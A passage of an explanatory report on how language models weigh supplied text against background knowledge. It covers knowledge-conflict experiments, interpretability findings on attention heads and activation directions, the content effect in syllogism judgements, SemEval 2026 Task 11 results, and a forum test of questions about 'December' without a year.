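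Few of the models' wrong answers seem to come from recalling facts about the real subjects. If recall were the main cause, the wrong answers about Velanthor would often be the right answers about the real country. Tighidet and colleagues found this in only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions. They also tested four models on texts that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. This should make recall more likely, but the rate was still only about 2% to 3%.

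This differs from the results for simple facts, probably because training data rarely contains the answer to a question such as how many years passed between two events in a country's history. Familiarity must help in some other way, perhaps by making it easier to keep track of who did what. The experiment can't establish how it helps, and the invented texts may also be slightly harder to read because unfamiliar names split into more tokens.

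Mixing real and invented details creates knowledge conflicts, but the fully invented versions contain none, since a model has no background knowledge of Velanthor. Claude's accuracy was lowest, at 91.9%, when 80% of the details were invented, and rose to 92.3% when all of them were. Five of the other six models in this test showed the same pattern, but the increases were less than a percentage point and may be due to chance.

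Compared with OLMo-3 7B Instruct, the version that writes out its reasoning before answering scored 15.0 points higher on reasoning questions about the real texts and 12.6 points higher on those about the invented ones, so the gap between real and invented texts grew.

### Fame and the amount of evidence

Models tend to keep more firmly to facts about well-known subjects. Jeripity Venkata sorted 450 questions by how often people viewed the Wikipedia page of the subject. Each model first answered without any text. It then received a message that a new source disagreed, along with a false sentence. The table shows how often it switched to the false answer:

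| Model | Obscure subjects | Famous subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% |

Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the false sentence at least 97% of the time when it came before the question and the model had not yet answered. The subject's fame made almost no difference. When the prompt included the model's own earlier answer, that answer apparently served as a second piece of evidence to weigh against the new source.

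Not every switch replaced a correct answer, because the models had initially answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. In a variant where the prompt merely reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama accepted the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no statistically significant difference, so a model's resistance to a text is not a reliable sign that its own answer is right.

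Only some models favor their background knowledge more when the subject is well known. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models false statements about capital cities, such as that London is the capital of Poland. Of the 31 models, 17 were clearly more likely to answer with the real capital for countries that people write about more. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed almost no such relation. Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often overall, partly because small models hadn't learned many of the facts.

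The amount of evidence on each side has a stronger effect. Xie and colleagues varied how many of the passages in a prompt supported a model's original answer. These are the memorisation ratios on questions about people, places and works:

| Passages for and against the original answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% |
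| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 for, 0 against | 99.8% | 99.8% |

A single passage supporting GPT-4's background knowledge raised its ratio from 9% to 50%, although two passages still contradicted that knowledge. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. That may be too harsh when the passages are evenly balanced, because a reader then has good reason to let background knowledge decide. Relying on background knowledge is harder to defend when most of the passages contradict it, particularly as GPT-4 had answered nearly half of the original questions wrongly.

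The order of the passages affected some models, though it should not matter. With one passage on each side, PaLM2's ratio was 39% when the supporting passage came first and 72% when it came last. GPT-4's ratio changed by two points. These models date from 2023, so the figures may not hold for current models.

### How two similar questions fall on opposite sides

The form of a question can determine whether a model follows the text or its background knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false statement about a country's capital. When they then asked for the capital in a plain question-and-answer format, the model never favoured the real one. With the same facts and false statements, it favoured the real capital 95% of the time when it had to complete the sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

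The words "of course" may suggest that common knowledge comes next, so the two forms are not perfect paraphrases. The researchers also had chat models complete raw text, without the usual chat format or any written reasoning. Swings of this size are therefore unlikely in an ordinary chat, but the result shows that a phrase unrelated to a source's reliability can change which source the model follows.

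A simple way to picture this is to add up the support for each answer, as the network does with the scores of its tokens (what happens inside the network is more complicated). Take the two leases from earlier, one defining "winter" and the other "night". The scores here are invented:

| | Heating in "winter" | Drilling at "night" |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the lease's definition | 6 | 6 |
| Support for the ordinary meaning | 5 | 7 |
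| Chance of following the lease at temperature 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Source followed at temperature zero | The lease | Background knowledge |

The definitions are equally clear, but the drilling question mentions a bright June evening, which adds support for the ordinary meaning of "night". That small difference is enough for the model to use the ordinary meaning in the drilling question and the given definition in the other. Repeating the questions at temperature zero would not reveal the problem.

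We can estimate how often this could happen from the results for famous and obscure subjects. If we randomly pair a question about an obscure subject with one about a famous subject, Claude switches to the false answer on exactly one of them in about 30% of pairs (0.953 × 0.283 + 0.047 × 0.717), and Llama in about 47%.

Whether such a split is a fault depends on what the user asked for. Without an instruction, there is some reason for a model to rely less on an unsupported claim about a famous film than on one about an obscure film, because its background knowledge is more likely to be correct for the famous one. If the user has asked for an answer based only on the document, the film's fame should make no difference.

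## What inside the model chooses between text and background knowledge?

The network may have learned to choose between supplied text and background knowledge, although the loop that generates tokens has no separate step for this. Researchers look for such a learned mechanism by recording the numbers the network computes as it answers, changing some of them, and checking whether the answer changes. This requires access to the weights, so researchers outside the leading companies can do it only with open models.

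### Layers, attention heads and activations

The small open model Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each layer updates the list of several thousand numbers that represents each token. These numbers, called activations, change with every prompt, unlike the weights.

Part of each layer works on each token's list separately. The rest consists of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?", a head might copy information about "London" to the end of the question. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the final token's list, so any information that affects whether it answers London or Paris has to reach that list.

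An activation may differ between two prompts only because their wording differs. Researchers use activation patching to test whether it affects the answer. They save the activation when the model runs on the first prompt, then substitute it for the corresponding activation when the model runs on the second. If the second answer changes to match the first, the activation carries information that affects the answer.

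### One direction in one layer

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, combined a knowledge conflict with an instruction. Each item has a false text, such as "The capital of France is London", and a question about it. In one version, the prompt tells the model to listen only to the text, so the right answer is London. In the other, it tells the model to ignore the text, so the right answer is Paris. An item counts only if the model gets both versions right:

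pair accuracy = items with both answers right / all items

A model that always repeats the text gets half the prompts right but has a pair accuracy of 0%. After fine-tuning (further training) on 2,048 examples, Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B reached 85% to 95%.

The researchers then patched the final-token output of Llama's attention heads from one version of a prompt into the other. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But the text's answer had a low probability inside the network until after layer 24. They infer that the earlier layers record which source to use and later ones fetch the matching answer. Layer 24 seems to help fetch both answers, because they couldn't transfer either one without patching it.

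Next they looked for the record itself in layer 16. They assumed it was a single number, which they could compute as a weighted sum of the activations in the final token's list. The weights in such a sum define a direction. If h is the list, u is the direction (scaled to length 1) and u·h is the weighted sum, this formula sets the sum to a chosen value c and leaves the rest of the list's information alone:

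h′ = h + (c − u·h)u

For example, suppose the list had only two numbers, h = (5, 0), and the direction was u = (0.6, 0.8). The weighted sum is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. To set it to −6, we subtract 9 × (0.6, 0.8) from the list, which gives h′ = (−0.4, −7.2).

The researchers trained u so that swapping this number between the two versions of a prompt would switch the answer. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the number to 6 for the text or −6 for background knowledge. The fine-tuned model's pair accuracy was 83%, compared with 95% with the written instruction.

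The same direction also worked in some versions of Llama without the fine-tuning. The ordinary version, which its developer had trained to follow instructions, scored 73%, well above its result with the written instruction. The base version, which has had only pretraining, scored 0% when given just the text and the question, but it scored above the fine-tuned model's 83% when the prompt included ten worked examples. The direction apparently selects between two answers but doesn't get the model to answer in the first place.

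Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Mistral and Gemma, and suggest that this mechanism may be fundamental to many language models. But they trained u to switch answers, so setting the number might override the model's usual process without being part of it. Two results make this less likely. The direction also worked in versions of the model that they hadn't used to find it. And across versions of Llama, pair accuracy was higher where the number differed more between the two written instructions (a correlation of 0.91).

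The method worked better when the model could copy its answer from the text than when it had to reason from it. For example, a model asked for (5 + 1)/2 can copy the 7 if the text contains "(5 + 1)/2 = 7", but it still has to divide by two if the text contains only "5 + 1 = 8". The lease that defines "winter" resembles the second case, because answering a tenant's question about 10 October requires combining the definition with the heating clause.

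### Attention heads that swap roles

Earlier studies tried to trace this choice to individual attention heads. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) examined two older models, including GPT-2 XL. In the later layers they found "memory heads", which recalled an answer learned in training, and "context heads", which retrieved one from the text. They then removed heads of one kind or the other from eight models. On questions about capital cities, removing context heads raised the share of answers from background knowledge from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share from the text from 50.3% to 88.8%.

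The term "memory head" may be misleading, though. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) identified two heads in the smallest GPT-2 that strongly favoured the remembered answer. Without them, the model gave that answer 0.65% of the time instead of 4.13%. Yet these heads drew mainly on the false word in the text. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that strengthening such heads could also suppress the true answer in prompts that contained a true statement. The heads therefore seem to discourage copying in general, which probably explains the earlier result. Their effect also varied by subject area, especially in the larger of the two models tested.

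Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the form of the conflict changes. Their test set, which Fouilhé and colleagues later used under the name ParaConflict, presents the same false answer either in a single sentence or in a coherent passage that supports it. They switched off one head at a time in a small Gemma model and measured how the probability of the text's answer changed. These four heads had the largest effect in the single-sentence case:

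| Head switched off (layer, number) | Single false sentence | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four reversed their effect, although the question and the false answer were the same.

Changes to several heads also interfered with one another. With a coherent passage, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head that helped most when switched off alone raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14, even though switching off any one of them helped. Li and colleagues explain that a head's effect depends on what earlier layers have added to the list, so changing one head can alter what later heads do.

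They also show mathematically how a head could come to do both jobs. In a simplified network with two layers, training on both fact recall and copying from the prompt can produce a single head that does both. When a prompt allows either, the network gives the remembered answer if

e^(C₂) × C₄ > e^(C₁) × C₃

and otherwise the copied one. C₂ and C₁ are how strongly the head draws on the question's subject and on the word it could copy, and C₄ and C₃ are how strongly it then promotes the remembered and the copied answer. This resembles the invented scores for the two leases, in which the source with more support won.

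### Can both accounts be right?

The direction can be stable even if heads change roles, because it describes the final token's list, which many heads add to. Different heads could set the number in layer 16 for different prompts without changing what the number means. The number could also explain why later heads change roles. Minder and colleagues suspect that layer 24 fetches either the text's answer or the remembered one, depending on the number. If so, a head in that layer would look like a context head in one prompt and a memory head in another.

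But none of these studies tested that link directly. They used different models, and the prompts used to find the direction always named the source, while those in the study of Gemma's heads did not. A direct test would record the number in prompts where heads reverse their effect.

A single direction is probably also too simple when the text and background knowledge don't directly conflict. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, studied the same three model families on questions where the two sources may also agree or each supply part of the answer. They used two directions, one for each source, because a single number for the balance between them can't distinguish heavy reliance on both from light reliance on both.

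They also tracked the models' use of both sources, token by token, through written explanations. The models drew on both, but slightly more on background knowledge. Near the final answer, the models relied more on the text if the two sources conflicted and more on background knowledge if the sources agreed. A model that reasons in writing may therefore shift between sources several times within one answer.

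### When the prompt does not name a source

People who ask about a document often don't say whether the model should rely on it alone. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested a case closer to this by varying how reliable a false claim sounded. Qwen2.5 7B followed the text 90% of the time for wordings such as "The grass is definitely purple", but only 14% for wordings such as "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple".

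The researchers found a direction for this difference using only prompts in which the claim was true. This addresses the worry about the previous study, since they did not choose the direction because it could switch answers. They then swapped the values along it between confident and doubtful versions of false claims, in eight layers. By their measure, the swap reproduced 68% of the difference in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, another small open model. Swapping values along random directions had almost no effect.

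These percentages are out of a maximum of 200%, because the measure adds the effect of making doubtful claims more persuasive to that of making confident claims less so. On average, the answers moved only 15% to 34% of the way to a complete exchange. In Llama and OLMo, control directions designed to resemble the model's normal activity had nearly the same effect. The evidence that the model itself uses this direction is therefore fairly good for Qwen but weak for Llama and OLMo, and even in Qwen most of the difference remains unexplained.

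The direction also transferred poorly between tasks. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction learned from colours scored 9% on the same scale, compared with 57% for one learned from the material questions themselves. If all models had one general switch between sources, the colour direction should have done better. Minder and colleagues found that their direction worked on other sets of questions, but they used a different method and explicit instructions.

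These studies suggest a possible explanation for inconsistent answers. When a prompt doesn't say whether to use the text or background knowledge, the model may be almost evenly balanced between the two, so small cues determine which one it uses. The bright evening in the question about drilling could be such a cue.

Irrelevant text can affect a model's answers. When Shih and colleagues added redundant sentences to questions about countries, the gap between confident and doubtful wordings shrank from 45 to 12 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues put a passage about plant cells between a false statement and the question. One small model then followed the false statement 93% of the time, up from 29%, while some other models followed it less often than before. But neither result shows that the extra text worked by shifting an internal balance between the text and background knowledge.

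Another possible explanation for the two leases is that the model gives the text the same weight in both questions but has learned the ordinary meaning of "night" more firmly than that of "winter". In the formula above, C₄ would then be larger for "night", and the two answers would come from different sources.

Researchers could test the hypothesis using pairs of similar questions that do not specify a source, where a model answers one question from the text and the other from its background knowledge. They would first find a direction using other questions, then measure the value along it for both questions in each pair. If the hypothesis is right, both values should lie between those produced by the two explicit instructions, but on opposite sides of the tipping point. Swapping the values should also swap which source the model uses for each question, while the same test with control directions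 should have little effect. If the two values are the same, or swapping them changes nothing, something else must cause the switch in that model.

A positive result in a small model might not apply to current chatbots. The studies that altered activations used models with at most 13 billion weights, and mostly questions with very short answers. The leading models are likely much larger, and many reason at length before they answer. The conflicts were also mostly artificial. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in text that search systems retrieve, and that artificial tests exaggerate their effect. A useful test would therefore include real leases or medical records, and the companies that hold the leading models' weights would have to run it.

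## Do models confuse what follows from the premises with what is true?

Logic problems are a strict test of whether a model relies only on the supplied text. The prompt gives premises and asks whether a conclusion follows from them, so the conclusion's truth shouldn't matter. Yet many models reject valid arguments with false conclusions and accept invalid arguments with true ones. The strongest models now rarely make these mistakes on short textbook arguments.

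### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

Most of this research uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion that together connect three terms. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity depends only on the argument's form, so a valid argument can have false premises and a false conclusion. A conclusion is plausible, or believable, if it agrees with the facts.

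Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each combination:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

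The two arguments have the same invalid form, but the mistake is easier to miss in the one about roses because roses really are flowers. A model that rejects the argument about mice but accepts the one about roses has used background knowledge when it should have judged only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

The content effect is the degree to which a conclusion's plausibility affects judgements of whether it follows from the premises. Evans, Barston and Pollard found in 1983 that people often accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias in language models.

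### Measuring the content effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in ten open models with 4 billion to 32 billion weights. Of the 64 possible pairs of premises in a syllogism, 27 allow a valid conclusion. The researchers filled in each of the 64 pairs with ten sets of terms, such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines", once to get a true conclusion ("Some dogs are canines") and once to get a false one ("Some dogs are cats"). They tested the models on 384 of the resulting 1,280 syllogisms.

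Each model judged the arguments twice, once with a one-word answer and once after written reasoning. These are the results for two of the models:

| Accuracy on | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 97.7% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.7% | 90.8% | 97.5% |
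| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.017 |

The content effect is the average of two differences. One is how much better the model does on valid arguments when the conclusion is plausible, and the other is how much better it does on invalid arguments when the conclusion is implausible. For Qwen2.5-32B without reasoning:

valid arguments: 100 − 60.92 = 39.08 points

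invalid arguments: 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54 points

content effect: (39.08 + 30.54)/2 = 34.81 points, or 0.348

A model that judged every argument by its conclusion alone would score 1. One that called every argument invalid would score 0, because it would get all the valid arguments wrong and all the invalid ones right, whatever their conclusions.

The bias makes answers inconsistent. Qwen2.5-32B gives different verdicts on 39% of pairs in which both arguments are valid but one has a plausible conclusion and the other an implausible one.

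All ten models showed some content effect when they answered directly, from 0.063 for Qwen3-32B to 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B. Seven did worst on valid arguments with false conclusions. Qwen2.5-7B rejected 71% of those. The best-known form of the bias is accepting an invalid argument for a true conclusion. A model with a similar weakness in reading contracts would miss the consequences of an unusual definition, such as heating being due in early October.

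Written reasoning reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models. The exception, Qwen3-32B, had little bias to begin with. For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports a remaining effect of 0.014 in its main results and 0.017 in its detailed results, a smaller difference than one changed answer can make. Qwen2.5-7B still had an effect of 0.147 with reasoning.

### Overlapping directions for "valid" and "true"

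Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked inside the networks for the source of the confusion. They recorded the activations at the last token before the answer and averaged them separately for the arguments a model called valid and those it called invalid. Subtracting the second average from the first gave a direction for "valid". They found a direction for "true" in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true. (The direction for following the text or background knowledge, described earlier, came from a different method.)

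In the later layers of Qwen2.5-32B, adding or subtracting one of these directions reversed nearly all of the model's answers on the matching task. The researchers compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and usually close to 0 for unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The "valid" and "true" directions scored 0.48 to 0.64 in the two models in the table, so they overlap a good deal but are far from identical.

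The overlap also affected the models' answers. Adding the "true" direction could change a model's answer from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the "valid" direction could make it call a false statement true. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where using one direction in place of the other reversed more than three quarters of the answers.

The overlap might instead reflect a general signal for approval, since answering "valid" or "true" endorses what the prompt presents. As controls, the researchers compared the "valid" direction with directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one word names a broader category than another. Neither was very similar to it (−0.17 to 0.13). This shows that not all two-way choices have similar directions inside the network, but it doesn't test for an approval signal, because neither control task involves endorsing a claim.

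Comparing models gives some reason to think the overlap matters. Among 57 combinations of model and prompt, those with more similar directions tended to have larger content effects, with an increase of about 0.06 for each 0.1 increase in similarity. But the overlap can't explain why written reasoning helps, because the two directions were about as similar with reasoning as without it, even though reasoning nearly eliminated the bias in several models.

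The researchers also tried to separate judgements of validity from judgements of truth. They subtracted a model's average activations on the truth task from its average on the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result to the activations in one layer while the model judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made almost as many mistakes, though they depended less on what the conclusion was about. In Qwen3-14B the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and the paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. It also gives 96.7% as that model's accuracy with written reasoning, so one of the figures may be a copying error. The researchers chose the layer by comparing results across layers, apparently on the same test questions, which probably makes the method look slightly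 better than it is.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from training data, but they did not test this. Most valid arguments people write down also have true premises, so a model sees few examples of correct reasoning from false ones.

### Fourteen models, and a score that mixes two faults

Poddar and colleagues compared 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They started with 40 arguments and made three more versions of each: one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons" in place of the real terms, one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. They measured bias as accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on those where they conflict.

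By this measure, 12 of the 14 models were biased, by up to 46.9 points. The four most accurate models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6, had differences of less than two points. But the measure also picks up a habit that has nothing to do with belief. The researchers counted every nonsense conclusion as unbelievable, which left the four groups very uneven:

| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
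|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

A program that called everything invalid would be right on 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief agree (78%) and on 20 of the 78 where they conflict (26%). It would have a "bias" of 52 points without having read a word. More generally, a tendency to say "valid" or "invalid" regardless of content adds

52.4 × (share of invalid arguments rejected − share of valid arguments accepted)

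points to the score. The published accuracy figures make it possible to estimate this part for each model:

| Model | Accuracy | Reported bias | Due to the general tendency | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | +46.9 | +43 | +4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | +31.6 | +23 | +9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | +28.0 | +30 | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | +12.5 | +2 | +10 |
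| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | +0.9 | +1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | −13.7 | −25 | +11 |

The model with the highest reported bias, Llama 3.2 3B, rejected most arguments, including 84% of the valid ones. Gemma 3 27B accepted 93% of the valid arguments but also more than half of the invalid ones. This tendency to accept arguments made its score negative despite a content effect of about 11 points. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the content effect in the weaker models was much smaller than 47 points. It doesn't change the finding for the strongest models, which were almost always right.

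The nonsense versions also allow a more direct test, because a model can't have learned in training whether claims about "blargs" are true. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on the real and nonsense versions of an argument 99.2% of the time, which is good evidence that it was judging the argument's form. Llama 3.1 8B did so only 75.6% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B did so 92.1% of the time, but it answered "invalid" to almost everything, which is enough by itself to make its verdicts consistent.

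Arguments can be hard for reasons other than their content. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) reports that *SylloBio-NLI* (Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024), a study of biomedical syllogisms, found accuracies of only 23% to 70% in models given no worked examples. A model is unlikely to hold firm beliefs about every specialised biomedical claim, so these low scores don't by themselves point to a content effect. Replacing the technical names with invented ones, as with the blargs, would help to show whether beliefs caused the low scores.

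### A competition to remove the bias

SemEval is a yearly competition in which research teams build language software for the same tasks. Task 11 in 2026 was to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of plausibility. One syllogism in the training set has the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion that all canines are mammals. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. Two of the four subtasks were in English, one with irrelevant premises mixed in and one without. The other two repeated these tests in 12 languages.

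The organisers ranked the entries by a score that combines accuracy with the content effect, both in percentage points:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Their content effect, unlike the one above, is the average size of four accuracy gaps, regardless of direction. Two gaps are between plausible and implausible conclusions, and two are between valid and invalid arguments, so a system's general tendency to answer "invalid" also raises its content effect.

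The main English test had just 191 syllogisms, and the formula punishes small gaps severely. These results come from the ranking reproduced by Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, with the number of mistakes worked out from the accuracy:

| Place | Mistakes | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 9th | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| 12th | 4 | 97.91% | 0.02 | 95.81 |
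| 13th | 1 | 99.48% | 1.06 | 57.68 |

The system in 12th place made four mistakes, presumably one in each of the four groups, so they cancelled out. The system in 13th place lost 42 points for a single mistake because it made none in the other groups to cancel it out.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, examined this problem by simulating unbiased systems that make mistakes at random. Such a system with 98% accuracy would have an expected content effect of about 2.3, which cuts its score to less than half. Only four entries in the main English test had a content effect too large to attribute to chance. Except at the very top, the ranking is therefore weak evidence of which systems were biased.

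### Handing the logic to a program

Several of the perfect scores came from systems in which the language model doesn't judge the argument. Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument with letters, so that "Any animal that enjoys chasing mice is a feline" became something like "All B are A". An ordinary program then checked whether the argument's pattern was one of the 24 valid ones out of 256 possible patterns. The program doesn't receive the words "cat" or "mouse", so its verdict can't depend on beliefs about them. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also scored 100 by looking up the 24 valid forms.

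The approach matters most for small models. Kartáč and colleagues used a model with 4 billion weights to translate each sentence into a logical formula, then used a theorem prover (a program that checks whether a formula follows from others) to decide whether each argument was valid. On their 500 practice arguments, this raised accuracy from 84% to 96% and reduced the content effect from 14.7 points to 2.3. When the model judged the formulas in place of the prover, accuracy fell to 79% and the content effect rose to 20.2 points. The formulas still contained words such as "animal" and "bird", so logical notation alone is not enough to stop a model from using information about animals and birds from its training.

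Training can have a similar effect without a separate program. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on arguments that used abstract placeholders instead of real things, and it reached 96.3%.

The gain is small for a strong model. Gemini 3 Flash got 98.4% of the main test right on its own, and at least one of its supposed mistakes is debatable. It accepted the argument "No bikes are cars, and all bikes are vehicles, so some vehicles are bikes." Muhamad and colleagues attribute this to the plausible conclusion. But the conclusion follows from the second premise alone if at least one bike exists, and Kartáč and colleagues confirmed with the organisers that the competition assumed such categories are never empty. The competition apparently marked arguments of this kind as invalid because they aren't proper syllogisms, in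 which both premises are needed to connect the terms.

Kartáč and colleagues reviewed 31 errors by their own system and judged only six to be clear mistakes. The others came from wrong labels in the practice data or from differences between traditional and modern logic. A system with a perfect score has therefore matched the competition's conventions, but it does not necessarily reason better than one that scored 98%.

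### Why the method doesn't carry over to documents

Syllogisms can be translated into symbols because every sentence fits one of four types: all, no, some, or some not. But the translations are often wrong. When Akinfaderin and Diallo had a logic program decide every case from a language model's translations, it got only 74.7% right. It correctly rejected 98% of the invalid arguments but accepted just 52% of the valid ones. The errors came from the translations. A valid argument depends on every step, so one mistranslated sentence usually makes it invalid, while an invalid argument seldom becomes valid by accident. In one example, the model translated "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as "no humans are made of glass".

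They got better results by using the program only as a tiebreaker. Five combinations of model and prompt voted on each argument, and the program decided the 76 of 960 arguments where the vote was three to two. It overruled the majority 30 times and was right in 19 of those cases, which raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%.

The system built by Muhamad and colleagues scored 100% on the main test but 91% when the arguments came in several languages and included irrelevant premises. The model sometimes chose the wrong sentences as premises. A version of the system without a translation step failed on a French example in which "dog" and "canine" had both been translated as "chien", leaving only two terms in an argument that needed three.

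A lease has all of these problems and more. It contains hundreds of sentences, most of them irrelevant to any one question, and words like "reasonable", "usually" and "unless" that fit none of the four types. It also leaves out much of the knowledge needed to interpret it. Even to apply the definition of "winter", a system has to know that 10 October falls between 1 October and 30 April, so it could not answer the question without any background knowledge.

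Adding a logic program would not settle whether to use the text or background knowledge, either. The language model still has to write the formulas, and it might record winter as December to February because that is what the word usually means. The program would then correctly deduce from those formulas that the landlord owes no heating in October. The model would have chosen background knowledge over the text while translating, where a user is less likely to notice it.

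Strong results on syllogisms are therefore limited evidence about how a model reads documents. A syllogism is only a few lines long, and the model is explicitly told that only the premises matter. GPT-5.2 was given a similarly clear instruction in the experiments with contradicting passages, but implausible passages still made it much less accurate.

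## What happens when a question does not say how literally to take it?

A syllogism test comes with an instruction to judge only whether the conclusion follows, so its intended reading is clear. Everyday questions seldom include one. They may have both a literal reading and the one a sensible listener would assume, even when no document contradicts what the model has learned. Models don't choose consistently between the two readings.

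### A question about December

A forum post from 2025, *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, collected questions that name a month but no year. GPT-4.1 had to reply with a single word or name, and it usually gave these answers a probability close to 100%:

| Question | GPT-4.1's answer |
|---|---|
| Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December? | Yes |
| Were any mammoths still alive in December? | Yes |
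| What was the social status of the Black population in Alabama in June? | Enslaved |
| Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December? | Adolf Hitler |

Most listeners would take "in December" to mean last December and answer no to the first two questions. "Yes" is defensible if the question is whether Obama was ever in office in a December. But that reading doesn't explain "Enslaved", because there have been more than 150 Junes since slavery ended. When the post's author asked for a sentence instead of a word, GPT-4.1 typically described the era of segregation, which came after slavery.

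The clearest inconsistency concerns dates. GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100% when asked, without a year, whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, but 20% when the date was 12 December. This is probably because 7 December suggests 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on that day. But whichever year the user means, the right answer is the same for both days, so no reading of the question justifies the difference.

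GPT-4o was more likely than GPT-4.1 to read the questions as a person would, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was less likely to. But GPT-5 replied "Unclear" or "Year?" more often than GPT-4.1 did.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes to the mammoth question after reasoning that it asked whether the species "generally overlapped with December". When the user challenged this, the model defended its answer as the most direct and logical reading and offered one alternative, whether a mammoth was alive in the final December before the species died out. It never mentioned the intended reading, last December. Asking a model to reconsider its reading therefore doesn't help if it never considers the intended one.

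The author calls the post low-effort and ran few systematic tests, with no human comparison group. One commenter had taken the title to mean December 2016, near the end of Obama's presidency, and another pointed out that people ask who attacked America on September 11th without giving the year. The prompts also left out today's date, which the Claude app supplies, and a model without it can't tell which December was the last one. A commenter who tried some of the questions in that app couldn't reproduce the odd answers. Requiring one-word answers also discourages a model from asking which year the user means.

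The experiment therefore can't show how often ordinary users would get such answers. But these objections don't explain the gap between 7 and 12 December, because both prompts lacked a date and required a one-word answer.

Another commenter suggested that short questions with strict formats look like exam questions, and in its written reasoning GPT-5 did treat one of them as a test item with missing context. Repeating the questions with the current date added would show how much of the effect comes from omitting the date.

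### Walk or drive to the car wash?

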